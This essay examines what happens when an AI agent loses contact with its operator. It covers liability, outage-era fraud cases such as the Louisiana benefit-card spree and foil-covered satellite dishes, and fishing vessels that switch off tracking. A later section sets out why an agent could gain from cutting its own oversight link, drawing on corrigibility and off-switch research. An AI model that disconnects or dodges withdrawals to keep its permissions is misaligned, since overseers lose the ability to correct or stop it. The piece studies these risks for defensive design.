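*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without measures to limit its authority and revoke it. The paper also cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On that reasoning, an operator is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. It would do better to show that it had set sensible limits on the agent for periods when revocation couldn't work.

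### Knowledge and accepted actions

Revocation ends an agent's permission to act in future. Zhu and Wang's guarantee does not cover actions that a service accepted before its fence, information the agent has already seen, or physical consequences.

At the depot, an order that a supplier accepted at 09:15 still stands after the withdrawal arrives. Head office can ask to cancel it, but the supplier may refuse, charge a fee or already have sent the parts. If a mechanic has fitted them to a lorry, cancelling would cost more than keeping them. Some actions allow a short time to reconsider, so an operator could arrange for the supplier to hold offline orders for a day. The hold would have to be part of the original order, because the operator might not be able to add it later.

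Information the agent has already read is harder to take back. If the agent has read a door code, password or key, head office can change it, which makes the agent's copy useless without contacting the agent. But nobody can change a customer's medical history or the price a competitor has offered, and the agent may have passed either one to a sub-agent or another company. For such information, the operator has to decide before the link fails what the agent can read.

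## Fraud during outages and who bears the loss

When an outage disables a check, some people notice and take more than they are entitled to. Unlike thieves who cut a link on purpose, they did not cause the outage. Payment companies have rules about who covers the loss. An AI agent's operator needs such rules too, because somebody will bear the loss from anything the agent does after its permission has ended.

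### The benefit-card outage of October 2013

In the United States, people on low incomes can receive grocery benefits, often called food stamps, on an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. The card works much like a debit card, and a central system checks each purchase against the holder's remaining balance. In 2013 Xerox ran that system for many states. *Walmart to Get Stuck With Most of Food Stamp Shopping Spree* (Kim, 2013) reports that at 11 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 October, a backup generator failed during a routine test and the system went down in 17 states.

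The state of Louisiana had an emergency procedure. A shop could phone Xerox and get authorization for up to 50 dollars of purchases, a state spokesman told KEEL News, a local radio station. Kim describes this as a limit for each cardholder. Shops in the north of the state did other things:

| Shops | What they did during the outage | Most a customer could spend |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart in Springhill and Mansfield | Accepted the cards, reportedly without phoning Xerox | No limit |
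| Walmart in Shreveport and Bossier City | Accepted up to 90 dollars per shopping cart, with each cart as a separate transaction | No limit on the number of carts reported |
| Several other grocers around Mansfield | Refused the cards until the system returned | Nothing |

Word spread quickly in the two small towns. Springhill's police chief saw people take out eight to ten carts of food, and one person left with more than $700 worth. In Mansfield, police heard of customers who filled six to eight carts and came back later for more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Walmart* reports that the Springhill chief told the store's manager she could refuse service, but she had already asked Walmart's headquarters, which told her to accept the cards. Walmart confirmed the decision in CBS News' *EBT benefit card glitch sparks Walmart shopping sprees in Louisiana*, saying it wanted customers to be able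 to get food for their families. At about 9 p.m. local time, an employee announced that the limits were back, and customers abandoned full carts in the aisles.

Nobody had raised the balances on the cards that press reports described as having no limits. *DCFS Pursues Disqualification of SNAP Recipients Who Misused Benefits During Outage*, a statement from Louisiana's Department of Children and Family Services, explains that shops saved the transactions until the connection returned, a practice known as deferred authorization.

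About 12,000 of those transactions were returned for insufficient funds. Many customers had spent far more than their balance, and others no longer qualified for benefits. Those former recipients most resemble the depot's agent, because the state had ended their permission but their cards still worked when the shop could not check.

Louisiana DCFS's *DCFS Announces Initial Disqualifications Stemming from SNAP EBT Outage* reports that the 500 customers the state singled out as the worst cases tried to spend 315,386 dollars they didn't have, or about 630 dollars each. If shops had allowed each of them one emergency authorization of 50 dollars, they could have overspent by at most 25,000 dollars in total, or 8% of what they tried to overspend.

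A reasonable limit existed before the outage began, but it worked only if somebody at the shop picked up the phone, because the tills went on accepting cards either way. An operator who puts an agent's offline limit in a staff manual instead of in the software that releases the orders is also relying on staff to apply it.

#### Who paid

On 14 October, two days after the outage, Louisiana told shops that it would repay them only up to the balance on each card, so the shops bore the loss on anything above that. Walmart told Kim that the incident had no material effect on its US business. Neither of the state's statements includes a total for the overspending.

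The state blamed the outage itself on Xerox, its contractor, while Walmart and Xerox blamed each other. In The Hagstrom Report's *EBT glitch did not add to government costs* (2013), a federal official said that most companies that process benefit cards have a "stand-in" amount in their contracts for use during outages. The processor may be liable when customers overspend, but a shop that allows purchases above the stand-in amount may be liable itself. That is a sensible way to divide the loss, although the official said only that each party "may" be liable, which leaves room for legal disputes.

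The state also pursued customers. By late February 2014 it had disqualified six people and begun proceedings against another 25. A first offence disqualifies a recipient from benefits for 12 months, but this doesn't repay the shop. Some of those who answered the state's letters admitted what they had done, while others said the shop had told them it was all right because the federal government was shut down. The Springhill police chief thought the shoppers had broken no law, but a US senator quoted by the Associated Press (2014) called what they did "outrageous theft".

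### Dan Saunders and the nightly gap

In February 2011 Dan Saunders, a barman in the Australian town of Wangaratta, found that a National Australia Bank cash machine let him transfer money he didn't have from his credit card account to his savings. He explained in VICE's *This Australian Bartender Found an ATM Glitch and Blew $1.6 Million* that the transfers went through at night, while the machines were offline, and that the bank reversed each one about a day later. By then he had made another. Over four and a half months he spent about 1.6 million Australian dollars.

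Saunders told VICE that the gap ran from 1 to 3 a.m., but Smithers (2024), in *Man blew £1 million he stole from dodgy cash machine*, puts it between midnight and 1 a.m. A report in the NZ Herald mentions only late-night maintenance. The VICE interview is the better source for the hours because it gives Saunders's own words. He is an unreliable source for the cause, however, since he wrote in a first-person article for the NZ Herald that he still had no idea why the transfers worked and that nobody, including the bank, had been able to explain it.

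The bank did notice unusual spending. Staff phoned Saunders to ask whether he had made particular purchases, and were satisfied when he said yes. The staff had confirmed who was using the card, but the problem was that he was spending money that didn't exist. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent by checking only that an odd order came from the depot's software.

Saunders says he stopped by choice in June 2011 and that neither the bank nor the police had done anything to stop him. The bank told Smithers that it confirmed the fraud in May and immediately closed the accounts. Even if the bank is right, the transfers had been going on for about three months by then.

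He remained free for several more years and gave newspaper and television interviews to force a resolution. He then pleaded guilty and served a year in prison, followed by an 18-month community corrections order. Boss Hunting, an Australian lifestyle magazine, reports that he also had to pay the bank 250,000 dollars in compensation. If that is right, the compensation covered less than a sixth of what he spent.

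In December 2016, British customer James Ejankowski exploited a similar gap at Clydesdale and Yorkshire Banking Group. He took more than 99,000 pounds by moving money he didn't have between two accounts, always between midnight and 1 a.m., according to FinTech Futures' *Moronic UK hacker exploits CYBG loophole to steal £100,000*. He turned himself in on 26 December, saying he had 40 pounds left, and a court jailed him for 16 months (Infosecurity Magazine's *Fraudster Made £100K from Online Banking Bug*). Both articles describe a software fault and don't mention lost connectivity, so the case is better evidence about predictable gaps than about outages.

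### Bank of Ireland, August 2023

On 15 August 2023 Bank of Ireland's app and online banking failed while its cards and cash machines kept working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *BoI services working again after outage* (2023). Some customers could withdraw up to 500 euros that they didn't have. They could also move money to an account elsewhere and withdraw up to 1,000 euros, according to *Social media frenzy about ‘free money’ at Bank of Ireland ATMs* (Grantham-Philips, 2023). The news spread on social media, and by evening people were queuing at cash machines across the country.

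*What happens to people who withdrew money* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that Bank of Ireland ruled out a cyberattack, but that the cause was still unclear the next day. A month later, *Bank of Ireland had 'no role' in sending gardaí to ATMs* (Business Post) called the incident an IT error. It is therefore not a proven case of cash machines losing their connection to account balances.

This case still contrasts usefully with Louisiana because fixed limits stayed in force. The bank also knew who had taken the money. It charged the withdrawals to customers' accounts, where they became overdrafts, and said the evening's transactions were not a significant share of an average day's volume. It did not say how much it failed to recover.

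### Why the losses grew

In both Louisiana and Australia, the people taking the money knew when the check was down, and nobody was adding up what they took. Saunders could count on the check going down every night. In Springhill, shoppers heard about the outage from one another and could see that the tills were accepting every card.

The owners of the money also found out late, but Springhill shows that this is only part of the explanation. The manager and the police watched the carts go past for hours. They couldn't check balances, but they could see that something was wrong. The sales continued because headquarters had decided to keep selling.

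Springhill also shows that a shop's usual decline rate can be a poor predictor of its losses in an outage. The abandoned carts suggest that many of that evening's customers came because of the outage.

An AI agent does not stand to gain from fraud during an outage, but the people it deals with may. If the depot lost its link every Sunday night for maintenance, a dishonest supplier might notice that nobody at head office queried Sunday's orders and start charging more for them. A spending cap for each outage would only slow the losses. With a cap of 2,000 euros and an outage every night for four and a half months, as in the Saunders case, the agent could spend about 270,000 euros without exceeding its limit.

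Head office should therefore keep a running total across outages and review what the agent spent in one outage before granting an allowance for the next. Granting another 2,000 euros on reconnection without that review would repeat the bank's mistake.

### How payments assign the loss

Adyen makes the shop "fully liable" for failed payments, chargebacks (payments that the customer's bank takes back) and disputes on anything the shop processes offline. The shop decides whether to accept offline payments, and Adyen won't switch them on until the shop has set a maximum amount per transaction.

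Those terms also cover payments that the card's chip has approved, although Adyen considers these payments less likely to fail. In Mastercard's stand-in processing, by contrast, the issuer bears the loss.

Germany's domestic card scheme, girocard, is an exception. It allows chip-approved offline payments even if the shop has not enabled them with Adyen. In those cases settlement is guaranteed, so the shop doesn't bear a risk it didn't choose to take.

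| Payment during an outage | Who decided it could go ahead | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by the shop until the link returns | The shop | The shop, under Adyen's terms |
| Approved offline by the chip, with the shop's prior agreement | The shop and the issuer | The shop, under Adyen's terms |
| Approved offline by a girocard without the shop enabling it | The card scheme and the issuer | Not the shop |
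| Approved by Mastercard's stand-in | The issuer, subject to Mastercard's minimum limits | The issuer |
| Benefit-card purchase above the balance in Louisiana, without the phone call | The shop | The shop |

### Should whoever sets the limit pay?

Most of that table fits a simple principle, which is that whoever chooses the limit should bear the loss. It is the reverse of Li and Feigenbaum's principle that whoever bears the risk should choose the limit. The argument for it goes as follows:

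1. The party that sets a limit decides how much can go wrong.
2. That party usually gains from a generous limit, because more sales or more work can continue.
3. If somebody else pays for the mistakes, the limit will tend to be too high.
4. Making the same party pay gives it a reason to weigh the gain against the whole loss.

For example, suppose another hour of offline ordering is worth 60 euros to the haulage company but causes an expected loss of 100 euros. If the company bears the whole loss, it will stop the agent. If its suppliers bear half, the company gains 10 euros by continuing, even though the company and its suppliers together lose 40 euros.

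The principle works only if the parties know the rule beforehand. Louisiana had an established procedure, and Xerox said it had documented one for shops such as Walmart. But the public notice about repayment came two days too late to affect anyone's decision that Saturday. Before the link fails, an operator should tell its suppliers which offline orders it will pay for.

#### The cost of refusing

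A shop that bears every loss has a strong reason to turn customers away. People from Alabama to California couldn't use their benefit cards on the morning of the outage, and emergency vouchers were available only in some areas, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Food stamp cards working again, Xerox says* (2013). Grocers who refused the cards lost some sales, but families who depended on the cards may have gone without a meal, and no rule about overspending would have compensated them.

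This is a real weakness in the principle, which covers the losses from acting but not the harm from stopping. Louisiana's procedure avoided it by letting a shop that called for authorization sell up to $50 of food, with the shop bearing the risk above that amount. The depot could use a similar division, with head office honouring offline orders up to a published total and a supplier bearing the risk if it shipped more without asking. This would be fair only if the supplier could check the running total.

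#### The party that caused the outage

The principle also gives the company that runs the link no reason to keep it working. Xerox's generator test set off the events in Louisiana, but Walmart's decision not to phone determined how much the two stores lost. It seems fairest for Walmart to pay for the groceries it chose to hand over, and for Xerox to owe something for the hours when nobody could use a card normally, however carefully each shop behaved. Mastercard already does something similar by penalizing issuers that are unavailable too often, separately from any loss on individual payments.

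#### Limits that nobody consciously chose

An agent's limit can come from several people. A developer ships the software with a default, an operator leaves it alone, and a site manager overrides it on a busy afternoon. In Springhill the manager asked headquarters and followed its answer, so it was plainly Walmart's decision. At the depot it would be less obvious. If the software placed no limit on offline orders and head office never found the setting, both could say that they hadn't chosen anything.

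The girocard exception suggests that a party that never enabled offline action has a good case for not paying, and that whoever turned it on by default should bear at least part of the loss. Dividing the loss this way would also encourage developers to ship agents with offline action switched off, as Adyen does with offline payments.

### When the victim is an outsider

In every payment case so far, the loss was money and the party that bore it was connected to the transaction, but an agent that floods a street injures people who never dealt with the operator. Making the operator pay is still the right starting point, though it gives the operator a weaker reason for caution than it gives a shop.

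Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a small operator has assets of 1 million euros, and letting its agent run offline creates a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost 20 million. The expected harm is 200,000 euros a year, but the operator's expected loss is only 10,000, because a flood would bankrupt it and leave 19 million unpaid. If running offline earns it 50,000 euros a year, the operator will let the agent run offline, even though it is legally liable for all the harm. The Saunders case had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a court can order a barman to repay a bank but can't recover money he no longer has.

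Compulsory insurance would give the operator a reason to stop its agent sooner, because an insurer that had to cover the whole 20 million euros would charge at least 200,000 euros a year. This assumes the insurer can estimate the chance of a flood, which is hard for a new kind of system with little history. Insurers could start by asking about the staleness limit, because it is one of the few figures that bound what the agent can do alone.

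For harms such as death, which insurance can't make good, a regulator's cap on what agents may do offline is a more important safeguard than rules about who pays, because those rules apply only after the harm. Survivors still need compensation, and they should be able to claim it from the operator without first finding out whether a developer, a manager or a default setting produced the limit the agent was acting under. The operator can dispute responsibility with its suppliers afterwards.

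### What the law says about acts after authority ends

Courts have long dealt with people who acted on authority they no longer had, and more recently with machines that approved things they shouldn't have. Both bodies of law bear on who would pay when an agent acts on a stale copy of the rules, though neither was written for that case.

#### When a machine says yes

An Australian case shows how much can depend on the written terms. In 2010 a St George Bank employee wrongly marked Luke Moore's new account as having a relationship officer, who would approve or refuse withdrawals beyond the available limit. Mondaq reports that there was no such officer. Moore made more than 50 withdrawals over two years, apparently totalling almost 2 million Australian dollars, according to the BBC's *The bank lent me $2m so I spent it on strippers*.

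Moore's case involved an error in setting up his account, not an outage, but the authority that should have decided was missing in much the same way. A court convicted Moore in 2015, and an appeal court acquitted him in 2016. Under New South Wales law, a person can commit deception by causing a machine to respond in a way they are not authorized to cause. According to Stacks Law Firm, whether Moore had authorization depended on the terms of his account.

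The acquittal didn't entitle him to keep the money. The appeal judges accepted that he had acted dishonestly, and one of them remarked that the law has for centuries let people recover money they paid by mistake, as Gregoire and Nedim report. Saunders pleaded guilty, so his case was a poor test of the same question.

Operators should specify in their supplier contracts whether orders that the depot's software approves while disconnected count as authorized. If a contract doesn't cover such orders, a court may have to decide the question from wording that nobody wrote with outages in mind.

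#### When the agent's authority has lapsed

If a company withdraws an agent's permission to place orders, and apparent authority doesn't oblige the company to honour later ones, the common law often lets the supplier claim from the agent instead. This is because someone who acts for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

An agent can be liable for an implied promise that it has authority to act, even if it had no way of knowing that the promise was false. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors in England went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had lost the mental capacity to instruct them, which had ended their authority. The Court of Appeal ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs.

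The depot's situation is similar, except that the agent is software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay a supplier's claim. If courts extended the rule to software, they would have to direct the claim at a person, and the obvious candidate is the operator who put the agent to work.

#### When the agent is a defective product

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive has no special rule for lapsed authority, so a court would ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A machine that kept opening valves for six hours with no contact and no limit might well fail that test.

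A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control. The directive's recitals treat an update as outside the manufacturer's control when, for example, the owner fails to install it. An update blocked by a broken link falls between an update the manufacturer never supplied and one the owner didn't install, since the manufacturer sent it and nobody refused it. The injured person's better argument would probably be that the machine was defective from the start, because outages were foreseeable and the manufacturer had built in no staleness limit.

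The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, so contract and agency law would still decide who bears the 14,000 euros of unauthorized orders at the depot. A family whose home flooded could use the directive to claim against the manufacturer. But if the machine wasn't defective and the operator had set a reckless limit, the family would have to claim against the operator under national law, and would often have to prove negligence.

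## Deliberate disconnection by the party being supervised

The shoppers in Springhill took advantage of an outage that somebody else had caused. In a deliberate disconnection, someone who gains from the missing check cuts the oversight link. That person can also choose when to cut it, so the outage is likely to come just when the check would have mattered.

The depot's link could have failed at 09:00 for any of four reasons.

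| Cause | Example at the depot | Who gains from the missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A digger cuts the cable | Nobody set out to gain |
| Outside attacker | A dishonest supplier disables the link before raising its prices | The supplier |
| Operator | The depot manager unplugs the router so that parts keep coming | The manager |
| Agent | The agent shuts down the link and keeps its permission to buy | Nobody directly, but the agent gets further towards its goal |

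An operator can also cut a link for maintenance or plan for a period without contact, as NASA did with Curiosity. Those cases don't count as deliberate disconnection because nobody is trying to avoid oversight.

All four look the same from head office. Messages stop at 09:00, and the link that would normally carry an explanation is down. The depot's records may help later, but whoever cut the link may also control them. Independent sources provide better evidence, such as a telephone company that knows about a damaged cable or a neighbouring business that lost service at the same minute.

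An outage can also begin by accident and be prolonged deliberately. For example, a storm might bring down the link at 09:00, and a manager who enjoys the freedom might not report it until the afternoon.

### Foil on the roof

In September 2013, thieves in Kansas City, Missouri, put aluminium foil over the satellite dishes that shops used to send card payments for approval. With the dishes blocked, the thieves could pay with counterfeit, stolen or maxed-out cards. The Associated Press (2013) reported that police knew of three affected businesses, while *Low-Tech Scheme Targets Small Merchants* (Kitten, 2013) put the number at about four. In one case a thief bought $1,665 worth of cigarettes. Police gave no total for the losses.

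Owners could go for hours without noticing because the dishes were on the roof. Police detained three suspects who had returned to one of the shops and tried a bad card again. According to KCUR's *Thieves Use Aluminum Foil To Scam Businesses* (2013), a police sergeant said that the people who covered the dishes then told friends where to shop. People who took no part in a deliberate disconnection can therefore exploit it too.

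The foil worked because shops thought the loss of connection was accidental. According to Marketplace's *Foiled by foil*, which relays a Businessweek report on an FBI warning, shops assumed the connection was down temporarily, as it occasionally was. They approved the sales and bore the losses.

That was a reasonable policy for ordinary outages. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security (2014) that allowing occasional fraud is probably cheaper than losing every legitimate sale while a service is down. A commenter there replied that a shop has options between the two, such as asking for identification, but that designing them hadn't been worth the cost until an attack made fraud and outages coincide. The second point matters more, because if thieves cause some of the outages, a dead link is itself a reason to suspect the next large purchase.

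#### Later cases and a refusal in Cicero

American Banker's *'Tin Foil' Payment Fraud Scheme Resurfaces at Gas Stations* reports that a fuel distributor warned of thefts using this method at several Chevron stations. In Jupiter, Florida, the attempt failed because two people covered a dish that the station no longer used. In Michigan City, Indiana, thieves took fuel even though the station's backup computer had started up as intended. The backup detected bad cards only after the purchase, according to Lite 98.7's *Is it possible to steal gasoline using tinfoil*, which relays a local television report. A backup system that records an AI agent's actions but doesn't check them beforehand would likewise fail to prevent unauthorized ones.

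American Banker's *Wary Gas Station Clerk Foils Card Theft Attempt* describes two men who wrapped foil around the antenna at a Marathon station in Cicero, Illinois, then tried to pay by card. When the terminal didn't accept the card, they asked the station's operator to authorize the payment by hand. The operator refused, checked the surveillance tape after they left, and saw them climbing onto the roof.

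The refusal lost the station one sale at most. The operator didn't need to know about the foil, because they declined first and looked for the cause afterwards. Staff who can override an agent's offline limits need to do the same, especially when the person asking for the override would benefit from it.

#### What merchants did about it

Police in Kansas City told shops to check their satellite dishes throughout the day and transmit card data more often, to catch problems sooner. They also asked owners to watch for anyone climbing on the roof and to leave any foil in place as evidence, as Nextgov's *Tin foil hat crowd stifles mom-and-pop store payments* reports. Some petrol stations had already put razor wire around the dish or lubricated the walls.

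Simon Gamble of Mako Networks, a network security company, told American Banker that stations need a backup system or an alert when they go offline. Mako has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is sound, because an alert works whatever the cause of the outage, while razor wire protects only one dish from one kind of interference. Gamble also expected chip cards to resolve the problem. They make counterfeits much harder to use, but a shop that overrides an offline decline and hands over the goods can still lose the money.

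These cases show that people will cut a connection to avoid being checked, even for modest sums. They don't show how common this is, because police learn only of thefts that somebody noticed.

### Fishing vessels that go dark

The thieves didn't belong to the shops whose links they blocked, but at sea the party being observed often controls the equipment. Large vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, but researchers now use satellites to pick up its signals and track fishing fleets. It serves as only half of an oversight link, because it reports what a vessel does but doesn't send the crew new rules.

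A gap in a vessel's signal can have an innocent cause. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic causes of gaps: too many vessels transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the vessel or the receiver, and the crew switching off the transmitter.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to isolate the third cause in signals from 2017 to 2019. They narrowed down the gaps as follows:

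1. They kept only gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Nearer the coast, signals interfere with one another and drop out as vessels move between land and satellite receivers.
2. They removed areas where satellites would normally receive ten or fewer positions per vessel per day.
3. They removed gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.
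4. From the rest, they selected gaps that followed a period of good reception, using a threshold of 14 positions in the preceding 12 hours.

They chose the last rule by testing several candidates against gaps that another satellite company had labelled. They found 55,368 suspected cases of disabling. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of vessel activity, depending on how very long gaps are counted.

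In the test, 86% of the gaps the rule flagged were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent ones. Welch and colleagues report a combined score of 0.739, which gives extra weight to avoiding false accusations. These figures imply that the rule caught only about half of the deliberate gaps. That balance is sensible for a study that names fleets and countries, but an alarm meant to catch a dangerous agent would need to miss fewer deliberate gaps.

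#### Deliberate but lawful

A supervisor can know that a crew switched off its transmitter without knowing why. Welch and colleagues compared the places where vessels disabled their transmitters with the places where they fished. The best predictor of disabling was the presence of loitering cargo vessels that can take on a catch at sea, a practice that can help launder illegal fish. Disabling was also twice as likely as fishing to occur in or beside waters that two countries claim. The *Oyang 77* disabled its transmitter nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

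Other crews had lawful reasons for turning off their transmitters. Tuna vessels tended to go dark near reported pirate attacks, and trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. Off Alaska, US authorities could still follow the trawlers through a separate vessel monitoring system, which crews can't legally disable and competitors can't receive. In another case, a vessel turned off its own transmitter but left one running on its fishing gear. That signal revealed a transfer of catch to a cargo ship, and the transfer turned out to be authorized.

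An agent's operator could use the fourth step of the method by recording the quality of the link before each gap. If the depot's signal had been weakening for an hour, poor reception would be a likely cause. A strong signal that stopped at 09:00 would make poor reception unlikely, but it wouldn't prove intent, because a digger can also cut a healthy link without warning.

### Why an agent might gain from losing contact

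In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that someone who can't receive messages can't be deterred by them, and that a person may prevent a threat by destroying the channel that would carry it. This works only if the other side knows its message won't arrive. Otherwise, it may make the threat anyway and then have to carry it out.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a closer parallel to the stale permission. A motorist who sees a police officer's signal and ignores it is disobedient, but one who avoids looking may only seem stupid, and the officer has less reason to write a ticket. Adults likewise avoid asking for permission they expect to be refused. In both cases the advantage comes from a rule that treats ignorance more leniently than disobedience. An operator can remove much of this advantage by treating an agent that cut its own link as if it had received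 everything the operator sent.

For an AI agent, the argument has three premises:

1. Contact with the operator can reduce the agent's authority.
2. The old authority serves the agent's goal better than the reduced one.
3. The agent can affect the link.

If all three hold, losing contact serves the agent's goal better than keeping it. The argument assumes that the agent compares its options by how well they serve the goal, and that it notices losing contact is one of them. It doesn't require a survival instinct or any dislike of supervision.

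#### Contact can also add authority

One objection to the first premise is that head office sometimes grants permissions as well as withdrawing them. An agent that cut the link at 09:00 would miss a later increase in its limit from 200 to 500 euros. If it did not know whether the next change would raise or lower its limit, it might do better to stay connected.

This reply is weakest in the most important cases, when the agent has good reason to expect a reduction. It may have read about a coming budget cut, or know that it has just made an expensive mistake.

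#### A withdrawal is information

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) supports the second premise. It considers an agent that chooses whatever action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure, called a utility function. For almost any such function, the agent scores higher by continuing to operate than by shutting down, so it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown. The same reasoning applies to permissions, since an agent whose goal is full shelves will fill more of them if it is still allowed to buy stock.

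Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, offer the main objection. Their robot tries to do what a human values but isn't sure what that is. It has three choices: act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and *π*(*U*) the chance that the human allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

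Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the expected value of asking. The second is the better of acting without asking and doing nothing.

If the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, because the human stops only harmful actions. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, and if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm, it has a reason to keep the switch.

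A hypothetical order at the depot shows how this depends on the agent's confidence. The order will either gain head office 100 euros or cost it 200.

| Agent's estimate that the order is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking if head office never errs | Value of asking if head office errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 euros | 80 euros | 68 euros |
| 99% | 97 euros | 99 euros | 88.90 euros |

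The less certain agent does better by asking unless head office is wrong more than a third of the time, while the confident agent does better by acting alone once head office is wrong more than about 2% of the time. So the objection defeats the second premise for an agent that doubts its own judgement and trusts its supervisor's, but not for one that is sure it knows better.

Sometimes the confident agent would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The danger is that the agent itself decides whether its supervisor is as unfit to use an off switch as the toddler.

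Later work is broadly consistent with this account. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes the opposite risk, that an agent with too much uncertainty will defer too often to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee that it will, as the first row of the table would show if the head office were less reliable.

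Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty solves the problem, because the designers may have made a mistake in how the agent resolves its uncertainty. Suppose the designers tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might study which drugs satisfy people most, and still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Similarly, if the depot's agent judged head office's wishes only by how many lorries stayed on the road, it would learn nothing about those wishes from a withdrawn permission. It would gain from missing the message, however uncertain it was about lorries.

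#### Indifference, and a link that nobody repairs

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. This last requirement applies directly to a lost oversight link, but the agent needs another channel to report the loss.

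One proposed route to corrigibility is to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it. Let *N* be its score for normal work and *S* its score for shutting down properly. For each action *a* that it might take beforehand, the designers add to the shutdown score

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* if nobody presses the button] − E[*S* if somebody does]

with both averages calculated for that action. If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 10, the agent receives an extra 90 when somebody presses the button. It now expects 100 either way and won't pay anything to prevent the shutdown.

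But an indifferent agent also has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent prefers an action that is slightly better for its normal work, even if the action destroys its ability to shut down, because the compensation rises to cover the loss. An indifferent agent at the depot would have no reason to spend money cutting the link, but it also wouldn't spend one euro to repair it, and it might let a faulty router fail because maintenance interrupts the ordering.

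The compensation can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it has an expected score of 5 if it waits. If it builds a device that presses its shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because the compensation is calculated from the cases without a shutdown, which are now all heads. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015 met all their requirements.

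#### Keeping the agent away from the link

The third premise looks easiest to remove. If the depot's agent can submit orders but has no access to the router, it can't switch the router off. The premise is harder to remove for a mobile robot, because reception depends on where the robot goes, and choosing a route is part of its job.

Soares and colleagues object to relying on such barriers. They consider it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators and lacks only the means, since a very capable system may find a way that its designers missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

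Barriers to disconnection are worth including even though they are not enough on their own. Nobody yet knows how to verify that an agent has no incentive to disconnect, and locking a router cabinet is cheap. The lock also helps against a depot manager or dishonest supplier, whose motives won't change however the agent is trained.

#### How much the argument supports

The argument identifies an incentive for an agent to disconnect, but it doesn't predict how often an agent would act on it. The proofs concern idealized agents with explicit utility functions, and today's language models have none that anyone can read. Still, AI models have acted against their operators' wishes in tests, so the possibility is worth planning for. Neither Soares and colleagues (2015) nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) describe a deployed agent that cut its own link to keep a permission, and papers that old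 can't show whether one has done so since. There is much stronger evidence of people disconnecting deliberately.

### Making silence unprofitable

There are three main ways to reduce what anyone gains by cutting a link, and each works without knowing who cut it.

The first is to let authority shrink offline, through the staleness limits described earlier. At the depot, an agent with no offline limit can place 72 orders in six hours without contact. If it stays connected, it can place 72 unless head office withdraws the permission, so any chance of a withdrawal makes disconnection the better option for an agent that only counts orders. With a limit of ten offline orders, and a withdrawal that would come at the start, disconnection pays only if the chance of that withdrawal, *q*, satisfies

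*q* > 1 − 10/72

or about 86%. The limit therefore removes the incentive in ordinary conditions but not when the agent is nearly certain that it is about to lose its permission. Only an offline limit of zero removes it completely.

A second approach is to put the link, or a backup, outside the supervised party's control. The monitoring system on the Alaskan trawlers does this mainly by law, which forbids crews to turn it off. A depot could use a sealed device with its own mobile connection. The backup would need to deliver withdrawals to the agent as well as report its position or status.

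The third is to treat silence as a warning sign. G5 Cybersecurity's *Low-Tech Scheme Targets Small Merchants*, a summary of Kitten's article, reports that experts advise the merchants' banks to notice when a shop's transactions "go dark" for a long time. Only this measure, of the three, leads someone to check the roof.

#### Places with poor coverage

All three measures do the most harm in places where links often fail by accident. Under the ten-order limit, a city depot with one six-hour outage a month would lose 62 orders that head office wanted. A mountain depot with an accidental outage of the same length on each of the month's 22 working days would lose 1,364.

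Alarms have a similar problem, because most of them can be false when deliberate gaps are rare. Suppose a company's depots have 1,000 gaps a year, ten of them deliberate. A detector as accurate as the one for fishing vessels would catch about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 37 of the other 990, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. In the vessel test, 86% of alarms were correct because deliberate gaps made up a much larger share of the total. Staff at a depot with daily outages would soon ignore the alarm.

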